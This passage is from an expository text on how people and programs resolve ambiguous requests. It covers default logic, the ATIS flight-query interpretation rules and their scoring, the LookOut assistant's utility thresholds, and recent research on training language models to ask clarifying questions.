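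A rule that people stay ignorant would solve this problem, but it would also stop the traveller from learning the platform. Perrault could have given his rules more complicated justifications, but then he would have lost the guarantee that an extension exists. Appelt and Konolige also object that the persistence rule doesn't let people change their minds when they hear something new, as they sometimes do. If persistence were only a default, it would conflict with the rules for learning from others. In one extension the traveller would keep her old belief, and in another she would accept what the clerk says.

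Their remedy is a version of Moore's logic with a series of levels. The strongest evidence goes at the bottom, and a default at one level applies only if the levels below contain nothing against it. This always produces a single set of conclusions rather than competing extensions.

Level 0 holds the firm evidence about what the clerk and the traveller believe. Level 1 holds the defaults about speaking. Under these defaults, the clerk believes what he said unless level 0 shows that he doesn't. The traveller believes it unless level 0 shows that she doesn't, that she thinks he is insincere, or that she thinks he wasn't trying to tell her anything, as when someone tests a microphone.

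For the ignorant clerk, level 0 records that he doesn't believe the train leaves from platform 4. He therefore still doesn't believe it after saying so, while the traveller believes him. If she already thought the train left from platform 9, the result depends on where the programmer puts that belief. She keeps it if it is at level 0, but drops it in favour of what the clerk says if it is above level 1.

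Appelt and Konolige say they set out to provide a framework for different ways of revising beliefs, not to decide how people should revise them. So the programmer still has to decide whether the departure board is better evidence than the clerk. They implemented the theory in GENESYS, a system that planned what to say. It dealt with statements, and they only sketched how to extend it to requests. To handle "get me a ticket for the train", it would also need rules for how people adopt and abandon intentions.

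In *Abductive Explanation of Dialogue Misunderstandings*, McRoy and Hirst later used default reasoning to describe how people choose what to say. To interpret an utterance or repair a misunderstanding, they looked for the best explanation of the utterance.

### Replacing rules with probabilities

Once the clerk has applied a default, he treats "the 14:10 is hers" as being as certain as the timetable, though he can withdraw it later. Delgrande's *What's in a Default?* reports the philosopher Henry Kyburg's distinction between hedging a conclusion and hedging an inference. A clerk who reasons with probabilities hedges the conclusion, saying there is a 78% chance that she means the 14:10. If he uses default logic instead, he concludes that she means the 14:10, but by an inference he may have to take back.

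This matters more when he makes several assumptions at once. Suppose he relies on five defaults, each right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. All five will be right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵), but the extension contains all five conclusions without qualification. The rules also don't account for how serious a mistake would be. They lead to the same unqualified conclusion, the 14:10, whether the traveller wants to know the train's time or buy a nonrefundable ticket.

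Default rules can also miss conclusions that seem obvious. Suppose the clerk has one rule that most Saturday travellers want a morning train, and another that most Sunday travellers do. A traveller who says "at the weekend" probably wants a morning train too, but the clerk can't use either rule because he doesn't know which day she is travelling. Denecker and colleagues give a similar example and point out that someone would have to add a combined rule by hand.

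The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others answered some of these problems by interpreting defaults as statements about probability. On Pearl's interpretation, which builds on work by the philosopher Ernest Adams, "travellers want the next train" means that the probability that a traveller wants the next train is extremely close to 1.

Treating default rules as probabilities gives priority to the more specific rule. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 travellers ask about the train, 950 want the 14:10. Forty of the 1,000 have bicycles, which the 14:10 doesn't carry, and 38 of those want a later train. Both "travellers want the 14:10" and "travellers with bicycles want a later train" are therefore true 95% of the time. In default logic, two normal rules like these would conflict when someone arrived with a bicycle, until a programmer ranked them. A clerk using probabilities would look only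 at the 40 travellers with bicycles.

Probabilities also clarify the conflict between the 14:10, which leaves first, and the 14:30, which arrives first. If each traveller wants only one train, 95% can't want the 14:10 while 95% want the 14:30, so at least one of the defaults is wrong on days like this. Suppose the clerk told travellers about both trains on such days and counted what they chose. He might find, to use invented numbers, that 50% took the 14:10, 40% the 14:30 and 10% the 17:00. He would then know that naming only one of the first two trains would be wrong for at least half of travellers.

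Pearl required probabilities extremely close to 1 so that a reasoner could combine several defaults and still be almost certain of the result. Delgrande objects that this isn't what people mean by a default. "Birds fly" is true even though many birds don't. Most of the clerk's defaults are also much less reliable than Pearl required, but a guess that is right 70% of the time can still be useful at a station desk.

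Irrelevant details are also a problem for probabilities. From the fact that 95% of travellers want the next train, the clerk can't strictly infer anything about travellers in red coats, who might all want the 17:00. He has to assume that the coat makes no difference, which is another default. Reiter's rule doesn't require this assumption, because a red coat doesn't contradict anything. For the same reason, a program using the rule would also ignore a suitcase label for Sunday's sailing from Montreal, unless someone had told it what the label meant.

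## A written list of defaults: the rules for reading flight queries in ATIS

A logic such as Reiter's can show when a default applies, but someone still has to write the defaults. In the early 1990s, a group of American laboratories wrote a long list of them because their programs were competing in the same tests. The programs answered spoken questions about flights, a task called the Air Travel Information System (ATIS). DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for the work, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests.

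### Why scoring needed agreed meanings

All the programs used the same database, which at first covered flights between 11 cities. The laboratories had no agreed way to write down what a question means, so they compared the programs' answers instead (Hirschman, Bates and colleagues, *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding*, 1993). If a program retrieved the right flights, they assumed it had understood the question.

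This works only if everyone agrees which flights are right. Boisen and Bates, in *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, give the example "List the direct flights from Boston to Dallas that serve meals." People disagree about whether a flight that stops in Chicago without a change of planes is direct, and whether a snack is a meal. These two choices can produce four different lists, each correct by its own program's definitions. Boisen and Bates say that agreeing on what queries meant was one of the hardest parts of the job.

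The organisers mostly avoided the problem in the first test, in June 1990, which had only 90 queries. Bates, Boisen and Makhoul explain in *Developing an Evaluation Methodology for Spoken Language Systems* that it left out any query that was vague, ambiguous or dependent on what the speaker had said earlier. Even so, the laboratories had to settle what "mid-day" and "meals" meant. As they admitted more kinds of query, their agreements grew into a document called the Principles of Interpretation, which had about 60 points by November 1991. Version 3.0, *Interpreting ATIS Queries re the Database*, came out in October 1994.

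A committee with a member from each laboratory decided on new rules. Hirschman, Bates and colleagues (1992) say in *Multi-Site Data Collection for a Spoken Language Corpus* that in many cases, such as the snack, there was no single correct choice, and it mattered most that all the participants knew the committee's choice. McCarthy's bird-cage convention works in much the same way, except that the customer also has to know it. In ATIS, the laboratories knew the rules, but the people asking about flights had no reason to know them.

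The committee also had to be careful about changing rules, because a new rule could invalidate answers it had already approved, but it did change some. In the 1991 version, morning ran from midnight to noon and afternoon from noon to 18:00, but neither included its end points, so a flight at 12:00 was neither a morning nor an afternoon flight. In the 1994 version, both periods include their end points, so a 12:00 flight counts as both.

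### From a question to a reference answer

Annotators at SRI, the research institute in California, used the Principles to prepare the right answers. Hirschman and colleagues show how they handled one session:

1. An annotator read the transcript of a question, "show me flights from Pittsburgh to Boston on september fourth in the morning", and decided what it could mean.
2. The annotator rewrote it in a restricted form of English, "List morning flights from Pittsburgh and to Boston and flying on 9/4/91". The speaker hadn't mentioned a year, so the annotator supplied one.
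3. A second annotator checked the work, and a program turned the restricted English into a database query.
4. Other programs used the query to produce a minimum answer, which contained only codes for the flights, and a maximum answer, which added other relevant details such as times and airlines.

To score, a competing program had to retrieve everything in the minimum answer and nothing outside the maximum one. The organisers added the maximum because some programs might otherwise have scored by printing all the data they had on a flight, whatever the question.

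Annotation was slow. Hunicke-Smith and Bernstein report in *Annotation of ATIS Data* that each annotator completed about 190 utterances a week, and that about 6% of the annotations in an October 1991 rehearsal were incomplete or inappropriate in some way.

The list didn't end all disagreement. *DARPA February 1992 ATIS Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Dahlgren and colleagues, 1992) reports that after the test, the organisers corrected their annotations for 125 of the 971 utterances. Most of the corrections fixed plain mistakes in software, transcripts or annotations. Only 20, about 2% of the utterances, came from differences of opinion about how to apply the Principles or use the context.

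### What the rules said

These are some of the rules in the 1994 version.

| What the speaker says | How the annotators read it |
|---|---|
| "March third" | The next March 3, or today if today is March 3 |
| "A morning flight" | A flight that leaves between midnight and noon |
| "Around 4 o'clock" | Within 30 minutes of 4:00, morning or afternoon |
| "8:50" | 8:50 a.m. or 8:50 p.m. |
| "Wednesday night" | Wednesday 18:00 to Thursday 06:00 |
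| "Between Boston and Denver" | From Boston to Denver |

Some of these rules would also suit a travel agent. The first places a date without a year in the twelve months that begin on the day of the question, so "March third", said on 4 March 1994, means 3 March 1995. This is sensible because people rarely book flights for past dates. Travellers often describe flights by departure time, though "a morning flight" could also mean one that arrives in the morning.

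Other rules make a program easier to score but less useful. The annotators treated a preference as a requirement, so "preferably" and "if possible" had no effect. Suppose a woman asks for a morning flight to Denver, preferably nonstop, and every morning flight makes a stop. Under the ATIS rules, the correct answer is an empty list. A travel agent would tell her about the flights with a stop, since she said "preferably" to allow for this case.

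"Around" meant within half an hour for a time and within 10% for a fare, so "around $300" meant $270 to $330. For a date, it meant only that date, so a request for flights around July 4 would return only flights on July 4.

The rule about fares could do more harm. Airlines sold some cheap tickets only to people who booked well ahead, and the Principles said not to apply such restrictions unless the speaker mentioned them. If she asked on Monday for fares on Wednesday's flight, the correct list under the Principles would include a fare that had to be bought two weeks earlier, and she couldn't tell this from the list. A helpful clerk would leave that fare out or warn her about it.

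The annotators also ignored any suggestion in a question that there was exactly one answer. Under the ATIS rules, neither "the" nor anything else in our traveller's question about "the train to Montreal" would pick out one train, so the right answer would be the departure times of all the trains to Montreal. The Principles have no default that an unspecified flight is the next one, and the passage closest to the subject rules out such a default.

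### The earliest flight from Boston to Denver

Suppose someone asks at 15:00 on a Tuesday for "the earliest flight from Boston to Denver". In an invented timetable, one flight leaves at 00:50 on Saturdays only, and two others leave daily at 07:10 and 16:20. The rule for "earliest" includes three ways to read the word when the speaker hasn't specified a period.

| What "earliest" could mean | Answer |
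|---|---|
| Earliest after midnight, on any day | 00:50, Saturdays only |
| Earliest after 06:00, when the day begins | 07:10 |
| Earliest after the question | 16:20 |

The Principles require the first and rule out the other two. A traveller at Boston airport with her suitcase almost certainly wants the 16:20, if she can get a seat, rather than the 00:50, which won't leave for another three and a half days.

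But the test questions came from volunteers solving set problems, such as arranging job interviews in two cities within three days. At MIT, they received a $10 gift certificate for about 45 minutes of work. None of the volunteers had a plane to catch that afternoon, so "earliest from now" would often have been a bad guess about what they meant. For someone planning a trip on another day, the useful answer is probably the 07:10. The ATIS rule also gives that answer if we remove the Saturday flight from the timetable.

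The Principles don't explain the choice, but it helps with scoring because the answer doesn't depend on when the speaker asked the question or when the laboratory runs its program. For the February 1992 test, NIST posted the recordings to the laboratories on 6 January and received their answers two weeks later.

If the annotators thought the strict reading was clearly not what the speaker intended, they could add the reading they thought she did intend, but they still had to accept the strict one. A program that gave the woman with the suitcase the answer 00:50 was therefore certain to be marked right, while a program that gave 16:20 was marked right only if the annotators had added that answer. This encouraged developers who wanted a good score to follow the list without working out when it would annoy a traveller.

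### What the scores rewarded

Hirschman and colleagues report that the committee preferred literal answers to cooperative ones, which might include more than the speaker had asked for. The committee still wanted answers to be minimally cooperative, so that laboratories would not need one program for the tests and another to show to visitors. By 1993, Hirschman and colleagues were reporting that several laboratories' demonstration programs had begun to differ from their test programs.

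Of the three ways to respond to an under-specified request, only silently applying a default could earn credit in the tests. A program couldn't state an assumption, such as "assuming you mean any day", because its answer had to be a value or a table from the database. The scoring software counted a clarifying question as incorrect. MIT's program did ask questions outside the tests, when the laboratory used it to collect data. For instance, if a speaker gave only a destination, it asked where the speaker was leaving from.

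A program that wasn't sure could decline to answer. Until 1993 the main score counted a wrong answer as two errors and no answer as one. A guess with a 60% chance of being right would add 0.8 errors on average (0.4 × 2), which was better than the one error for not answering, but a guess with a 40% chance would add 1.2, which was worse. Dahl, Bates and colleagues report in *Expanding the Scope of the ATIS Task* that the organisers dropped the double penalty for the December 1993 test. After that, a wrong answer counted the same as no answer, so a program could guess every time without hurting its score.

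The double penalty may have overstated the harm that wrong answers did to the people in the experiments. Hirschman and colleagues mention a study of one system in which users noticed 90% of its errors before asking their next question, and lost several turns before recovering from each of the others. This suggested that a wrong answer was only about 1.25 times as bad as none. But the calculation counted only turns of conversation. Nobody in the study bought a ticket for the wrong day, and a traveller who did so because of an unnoticed error would lose much more than a few turns.

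In October 1992, the organisers also tried having people judge whole conversations. The judges could mark an answer as partly correct or a program's question as appropriate. They still used the Principles to decide which answers were correct, because they had nothing better. Hirschman and colleagues concluded that the next attempt needed definitions based on how useful an answer was to the user.

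### When context overrides a rule

Most of the rules in the Principles were defaults that the annotators could set aside when the context called for it. They normally accepted both morning and evening for "8 o'clock", but accepted only one if the conversation made the other unreasonable. "The 4:15 flight" normally meant the flight that left at 4:15, but it meant the one that arrived at 4:15 if the speaker had just seen a list in which one flight arrived at that time and none left then.

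Guidelines attached to the Principles explain how to tell whether a reading is reasonable, using reasoning close to Grice's. In one example, a speaker looks at a list of flights and asks which ones serve breakfast, and none do. The speaker then asks, "Which ones have stops?" This could be about the whole list or only the flights that serve breakfast. The annotators accepted only the first reading, because the speaker already knows that no flights serve breakfast and it would be pointless to ask which of them have stops.

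The annotators could carry over only words and phrases from earlier questions and facts from the correct answers to them, not anything that these merely implied. If a man mentioned that his sister was getting married in Denver on Saturday and then asked for flights to Denver, the annotators couldn't conclude that he needed to arrive by Saturday, which is the kind of conclusion Allen's station clerk was designed to draw.

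Norton, Dahl and Linebarger wrote in 1992 that they had added nonmonotonic reasoning to one of the competing programs, from the company Paramax, which used it to interpret queries. Such reasoning suits rules like the one for "the 4:15 flight", since a program can assume that 4:15 is the departure time and drop the assumption if it finds no flight that leaves then. We can't tell from the test scores whether it helped. Pallett and colleagues report that, because of known limitations, NIST's scoring software marked 20 of Paramax's answers to transcribed questions and 20 of its answers to spoken ones as wrong. NIST declined to change the software because the problem affected Paramax about ten times as much as anyone else.

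### Asking again without "today"

The annotators had to decide a harder case in the data for the November 1992 test. A speaker asked, "What flights are available from Boston to Denver today?" The data-collection program couldn't interpret the question, so the speaker asked it again without the word "today."

The annotators chose not to carry "today" over to the second question. Under their guideline, adding words from the previous question is probably unreasonable if the result would only repeat that question. This usually makes sense, because someone who has just heard about today's flights and then asks about flights in general probably wants to know about other days.

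This speaker, however, hadn't heard about today's flights. People often shorten a request when a machine fails to understand it, and they don't usually change their travel plans at the same moment. She had said "today" one question earlier, so its absence from this question is a poor reason to leave it out of the interpretation. A clerk who had caught the word "today" but missed the rest of her first question would surely keep it in mind.

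Still, the decision is easier to defend as a rule for a test. The program that failed to interpret the first question was the one that collected the data, which might not be the one NIST was testing. A better program would already have answered that question, so for that program the speaker really was asking again without "today". Hirschman and colleagues list such repetitions among the weaknesses of using recorded conversations. The decision may also have made little difference to the speaker, since a list of flights on all days includes today's, though she would have to find them.

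### Several right answers, or too many

When a query had more than one reasonable reading, the annotators stored an answer for each, and a program got credit if its answer matched any of them. In the session about flights from Pittsburgh, the speaker also asks, "are there meals on U S seven thirty two". A program could answer yes or list the meals. If a query asked for a flight at "8:50", it could give the morning flight or the evening one.

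This is fair to the programs, but it also means a program didn't need a good default for "8:50", because either guess earned full marks. A clerk would probably mention both flights, much as Clark's merchants covered both things a caller might mean. As Boisen and Bates describe the scoring, a program that listed both would have been marked wrong, because the software compared its list with each reference answer separately and counted any extra flights as errors.

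The annotators accepted up to six readings of a query. They considered a query with more than six "hopelessly vague" and left it out of the scoring, for what the Principles call practical reasons. A query can easily reach that limit. The Principles give three readings for "I want to go from A to B and C". The speaker may want to fly to C with a stop in B, to see the flights from A to both cities, or to fly from A to B and then from B to C. Adding "at 8:50" gives each reading a morning and an evening version, which makes six, and one more word with two meanings would make twelve.

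### The questions that nobody scored

Annotators put queries that were too vague into class X, along with everything else they couldn't match with an answer from the database. The figures for the November 1992 test come from *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1993), and the other rows come from the papers already mentioned.

| Utterances | Total | Share in class X |
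|---|---|---|
| Training data released by December 1991 | 5,595 | 24.0% |
| Test of February 1992 | 971 | 29.2% |
| Test of November 1992 | 1,002 | 32.7% |
| Later training data, from a larger database | 2,911 | 18.0% |
| Test of December 1993 | 965 | 19.9% |

Hirschman and colleagues found it remarkable that about ten pages of rules were enough to interpret some 10,000 utterances. The result is impressive, and it helped two new laboratories join the tests in November 1992. But the 10,000 include the utterances in class X, for which the rules gave no answer. The best program's weighted error that November, 12.3%, was measured only on the two-thirds of queries that had an answer.

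Class X included vague utterances, requests for things that weren't in the database, and recordings that stopped in the middle of a sentence. Any later question that depended on a class X utterance also went into class X. In the Pittsburgh session, for example, a recording cut off a question about a flight's classes of service. When the speaker then asked whether there were meals "on that flight", the annotators discarded that question too.

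The share also varied widely between laboratories. In November 1992 it was 16.9% for utterances collected at MIT and 55.5% for those from AT&T, where people heard the answers over the telephone and had no screen. Dahl and colleagues found similar variation in later data and thought it came largely from the different problems the laboratories gave people to solve.

Class X also included replies to a program's clarifying questions. If a program asked where the speaker was leaving from and the speaker said only "Boston", the annotators couldn't score the reply, because it made sense only as an answer to that question.

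## When a guess is worth the risk: from the LookOut calendar assistant to trained questioners

In the last ATIS tests, a wrong answer counted against a program as much as no answer, whatever the speaker wanted. Outside a test, the harm from a wrong guess depends on what the program does with it. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research took this into account in LookOut, an assistant that worked alongside Outlook, Microsoft's e-mail and calendar program. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) explains how LookOut decided whether to guess, ask or leave the user alone.

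### How LookOut chose

When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to see her calendar or schedule an appointment. It used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was higher, LookOut asked whether she wanted help. If it was higher still, LookOut looked for a date and time in the message, opened her calendar and filled in an appointment for her to edit or save.

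Horvitz sets the boundaries between these responses by giving each possible outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the outcome is for the user. The values here are invented.

| LookOut's response | She wants the calendar | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Doing nothing scores 0.2 even when the user wants the calendar, because she can still open it herself. Asking always scores below 1, because she has to deal with the question.

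If *p* is the probability that she wants the calendar, opening it has an expected utility of *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0, or *p*. Doing nothing has an expected utility of *p* × 0.2 + (1 − *p*) × 1, or 1 − 0.8*p*. The two are equal when *p* is about 56%. If LookOut couldn't ask, it should open the calendar above that probability and do nothing below it.

Asking adds a third line, flat at 0.8. It is above the line for doing nothing when *p* is above 25%, and above the line for opening the calendar when *p* is below 80%. So LookOut should do nothing below 25%, ask between 25% and 80%, and open the calendar above 80%.

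The thresholds depend on the situation. On a large screen, an unwanted calendar window covers less of what the user is reading. If this raises the utility of opening it by mistake from 0 to 0.4, LookOut's threshold for acting should fall from 80% to 67%. If the user is concentrating on something else, an unwanted window is more annoying, so the threshold should be higher. The program came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

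When LookOut had strong evidence that a user wanted her calendar but couldn't work out a specific day and time from the message, it opened the most relevant day, week or month and let her take over from there. Horvitz recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly when a program is uncertain. A clerk does the same when he hands a traveller a list of the afternoon's trains.

LookOut was also designed to make its questions less disruptive. It waited longer before offering help with a long message, since people wanted time to read it. If the user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a delay that depended on how likely she was to want the service. Horvitz reports some studies of this timing, but gives no figures for how often LookOut guessed right or whether its thresholds saved users any effort.

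### A threshold for the station clerk

A clerk who has just heard a question can't do nothing, so his choice is simpler. Suppose that a right guess costs the traveller nothing, a wrong one costs her *L* seconds, and a clarifying question costs her *q* seconds and always leads to the right answer. If the clerk's guess is right with probability *p*, guessing costs her (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. That is less than *q* when

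*p* > 1 − *q*/*L*.

Suppose a question takes 10 seconds, and a wrong timetable answer wastes 60 seconds because she has to come back and ask again. The clerk should guess if he is more than 83% sure (1 − 10/60). If he is selling her a non-refundable ticket and the wrong one would be as bad for her as losing 5,000 seconds, he should be more than 99.8% sure. In the earlier example where silence about the date raised his confidence from 70% to 78%, he should ask in both cases. At 94%, he should tell her about the 14:10 but still ask before selling her a ticket for it.

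He may do better to state his assumption than to guess silently or ask. Suppose that saying "the next one" takes one second, and that she needs ten seconds to correct him if he is wrong. If he guesses right 78% of the time, the average time lost is 13.2 seconds with a silent guess, 10 with a question and 3.2 with a stated assumption. Even if she misses half of his mistakes, a stated assumption loses 8.7 seconds on average.

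The formula holds only if a question always resolves the ambiguity. If it does so only with probability *r*, and the clerk otherwise has to make the same guess as before, the threshold becomes 1 − *q*/(*rL*). A question that works half the time lowers the threshold for a timetable answer from 83% to 67%. If the person asked can't answer, *r* is zero and asking only wastes her time.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with simulated users who can be uncertain, contradict themselves or wander off the subject. A model earns 1 point for finding out what the user meant, and loses a little for every word-sized piece of text it writes and for ineffective questions. This is close to the clerk's problem, except that the user's time spent replying doesn't affect the score. The researchers left out requests for which one reading was overwhelmingly likely,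 and treated the remaining readings as equally probable. So we can learn little from the test about how well models handle requests like "the train to Montreal", where a good default might make the question unnecessary.

A clear reply doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) separately measures a model's decision to ask and its use of the reply, and finds that answering correctly afterwards remains the bottleneck. The clerk's formula should therefore use the chance that the whole exchange ends with the right answer, which may be lower than the chance that the user explains herself.

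If the clerk can undo a mistake, *L* is smaller. If the ticket is refundable and exchanging it takes 100 seconds, the threshold falls to 90%. But she can exchange it only if she notices the mistake in time. If one mistake in ten goes unnoticed and loses the full 5,000 seconds, the average loss from a wrong ticket is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 590 seconds.

| What the clerk does | Average cost of a wrong guess | Guess if more than |
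|---|---|---|
| Answers a timetable question | 60 seconds | 83% sure |
| Sells a refundable ticket, and she notices every mistake | 100 seconds | 90% sure |
| Sells a refundable ticket, and she misses one mistake in ten | 590 seconds | 98.3% sure |
| Sells a non-refundable ticket | 5,000 seconds | 99.8% sure |

He also has to choose what to ask about. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests how language-model agents make this choice, using a test called Ask2Decide. It turns each decision into an optimisation problem, so a program can calculate how much a missing fact could change the best plan. It also includes missing facts that wouldn't change the plan, to catch agents that ask about everything. The traveller's favourite carriage would be such a fact if the clerk only had to tell her the time of the train.

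### Why language models tend to guess

Language models often settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and answer it, instead of following a rule like the clerk's. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this comes from how developers train models on preferences. In this training, a rater compares possible replies to the same message, and the model learns to produce replies like the ones the rater prefers.

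Suppose a user asks, "When does the train to Montreal leave?" and a rater compares the replies "At 14:10" and "Are you leaving today?" The second may lead to a better answer, but the rater never sees that answer, so he is likely to prefer the first, which looks complete. *STaR-GATE* (2024) likewise points out that preference training aims at good single replies, so models learn to answer from the original message alone.

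Zhang and colleagues propose letting raters continue the conversation before they judge it. Each rater answers the model's question, sees the model's next reply, and decides whether it was what they wanted. If ten people ask about the train and seven mean the next one, "At 14:10" satisfies seven of them, so a question rates higher if it lets the model give all ten the right time.

This scheme breaks ties in favour of answering directly, but otherwise it has no penalty for asking a question. Asking 100 people would score higher than answering them directly, even if the question helped only one of them. With the times from the timetable example, the questions would take 1,000 seconds of the travellers' time to save 60.

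Zhang and colleagues tested the method with simulated users. They took questions that people had typed into Google. Annotators had found one or more acceptable answers to each question, and the researchers treated each answer as what one user wanted. A language model, given that answer, then replied to the clarifying question as the user. The table shows scores out of 100 for how well the final answers matched what the users wanted.

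| How the researchers trained the model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| To answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| To ask, from examples only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| To ask, then on ratings of single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| To ask, then on the answers that followed | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Judging clarifying questions by what followed them clearly helped, but some of the gain may come from the simulated users. Asking for clarification improved the scores even when the original question had only one accepted answer and should have needed little clarification. The researchers discarded any reply that contained the answer, but a simulated user who knows the answer can still hint at it.

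The table also doesn't show that ratings of single replies make models guess, because the models in the last three rows all asked a question every time and differ only in how useful their questions were. When the researchers let a version of Llama 2 choose whether to ask, its choices matched human judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random.

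### Testing the explanation

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) tests the effect of preference training more directly. The researchers took written conversations, including some in which one person gave another emotional support, and had models write the supporter's turns. They checked whether the models asked clarifying questions at the same points as people. The human supporters asked them in about 3% of their turns, close to the rate in the block-building game, while ChatGPT 3.5 never asked any.

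The researchers then trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in two stages and saved ten versions during each. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate example conversations, which had no consistent effect on its agreement with people about when to clarify. In the second, it learned from preferences, and agreement fell as training went on (the correlation was −0.78). The preference data may help explain the drop, since questions of any kind appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones.

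This only partly supports Zhang and colleagues' suspicion. After preference training, Mistral asked for clarification in 0.93% of its turns, compared with 0.47% before. Both figures are tiny and the difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the training made it ask less often. Its timing did get worse. The preferences were also synthetic, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of human raters. The researchers did find that Llama models trained on human preferences produced fewer clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements combined.

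Mistral also rarely clarified anything before it saw any preferences. This may be partly because fewer than 12% of the example conversations contained any question from the assistant. *When and What to Ask* (2026) suggests a broader cause. Most training and most benchmarks give a model a complete question and judge only its final answer, so they don't reward asking. The ATIS tests had the same effect when they scored a clarifying question as an error.

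Telling a model to ask more isn't enough. When the researchers instructed ChatGPT 3.5 to clarify where necessary, it did so in about 1% of its turns, but its agreement with people about when to clarify was slightly worse than chance.

### Rewarding a question for what it reveals

Researchers have since tried rewarding a model for questions that bring in useful information. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes one version, CIGAsk. In one of its examples, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount", and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A model only prompted to clarify asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the question, and the model gave a wrong total. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant, learned that it was 2019, and gave the right figure.

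During training, the model earned rewards for three things:

- **The final answer.** The more closely it matched the correct one, the higher the reward.
- **The information gained.** A fixed copy of the model calculated how probable the correct answer was with and without the user's reply. If the reply raised the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain was the logarithm of 0.8/0.2, about 1.39, which the researchers multiplied by 0.3.
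- **The decision to ask.** The model gained 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question. It lost 0.3 for answering an ambiguous question without asking, or for asking about a clear one.

The researchers had a fixed copy of the model score the questions so that the standard for a good question wouldn't change as the model learned. When they let the changing model score its own questions, it asked for clarification on only 23% of ambiguous questions.

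With the full method, the model asked for clarification on about 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones in a set about company finances. After an earlier stage, in which it learned to imitate about 1,300 conversations that included clarification, it had asked for none on the test questions. Removing the reward for information made its answers after a clarifying question less accurate. Without the reward for the decision to ask, it sought clarification on 17% of the ambiguous questions.

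The model asks about 26% of clear questions, and most questions in this dataset are clear. If 16 out of 100 are ambiguous, as in the training data, it would ask about 14 of those and 22 of the clear ones, so more than half of its clarifying questions would be unnecessary. The same method worked better on another model, Gemma 2 9B, which asked about 81% of ambiguous questions and only 3% of clear ones.

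The reward for deciding to ask implies its own threshold. If a question has probability *a* of being ambiguous, asking earns 0.3*a* − 0.3(1 − *a*) on average and answering earns −0.3*a*, so asking is better when *a* is more than one third. This threshold stays the same if the 0.3 is changed, and it doesn't depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do. So this part of the training pushes the model to ask just as readily when the user only wants to know a figure as when the user is about to stake money on it.

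CIGAsk also depends on someone labelling the training questions as ambiguous or clear, and on a simulated user that gives sensible replies. When the researchers used a small model as the user, the trained model asked about only 46% of ambiguous questions. They checked eight of the small model's replies, and only one matched what the user was supposed to mean.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar reward to agents that handle customers' shopping and airline requests. A separate model reads the conversation and decides whether to ask the customer a question. In training, it received a reward if the reply made the customer's true goal more probable. The simulated customers gave details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the model could have been rewarded for vague ones. Across five agents,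 the model raised the success rate by 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps to each task on average.

They also tried rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good. With a small model, this lowered average success to 13.2%, compared with 15.4% for asking no questions and 17.8% for training on information gain. It also led the model to ask more than twice as many questions as training on information gain did. These success rates are all low, and there were only 165 test tasks, but the results suggest that a question can sound sensible without helping.

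Deng and colleagues' questioner asks its question after the agent has used a tool and seen the result. This works well when a search finds nothing, because the failed search shows what is missing. If the agent had used the tool to buy a non-refundable ticket, the question would come too late.

### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An agent may be unsure what to do even when the request is clear. If a traveller wants the first train to Montreal on Sunday and the clerk can't remember when it leaves, he should look at the timetable, because asking her what she meant wouldn't help. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, argues that a single confidence score can't separate this kind of doubt from doubt about what the user wants. An agent looking for a shirt might report low confidence because the shop has many similar shirts, or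 because the customer hasn't mentioned a size.

Matsnev's method needs no training. The prompt has the agent write two numbers at every step, one for how confident it is in its next action and one for how incomplete the request seems. If the second number reaches a threshold, the agent asks the user.

He tested this with five language models on online shopping and simulated household tasks, removing necessary details from half of the tasks. His measure combined how many of the incomplete requests an agent asked about with how many of its questions were necessary. On the household tasks, using the two numbers improved this measure by an average of 73% over using a single confidence score. The improvement over letting the agent see its earlier confidence scores was 36%.

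These results show that the agents became better at spotting incomplete requests, but not that they completed more of them. The method also uses the same threshold for the second number whether the agent is about to run a search or place an order. To follow the clerk's rule, it would have to adjust that threshold according to how serious a mistake would be.

### Fewer questions about programming tasks

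A request to fix a program can lack several details, and the person who reported the fault may not know all of them. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a model called CLARITI to ask questions about such requests. They had GPT-5 rewrite 500 reports of faults in real software, leaving out some of the information in each. In a sample of 700 rewritten reports, the omissions cut a programming agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%.

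They then estimated which kinds of missing information did the most harm. Error messages and similar details ranked first, followed by instructions on how to make the fix, though the margins of error overlapped. An error message may help by showing the agent where in the program to look.

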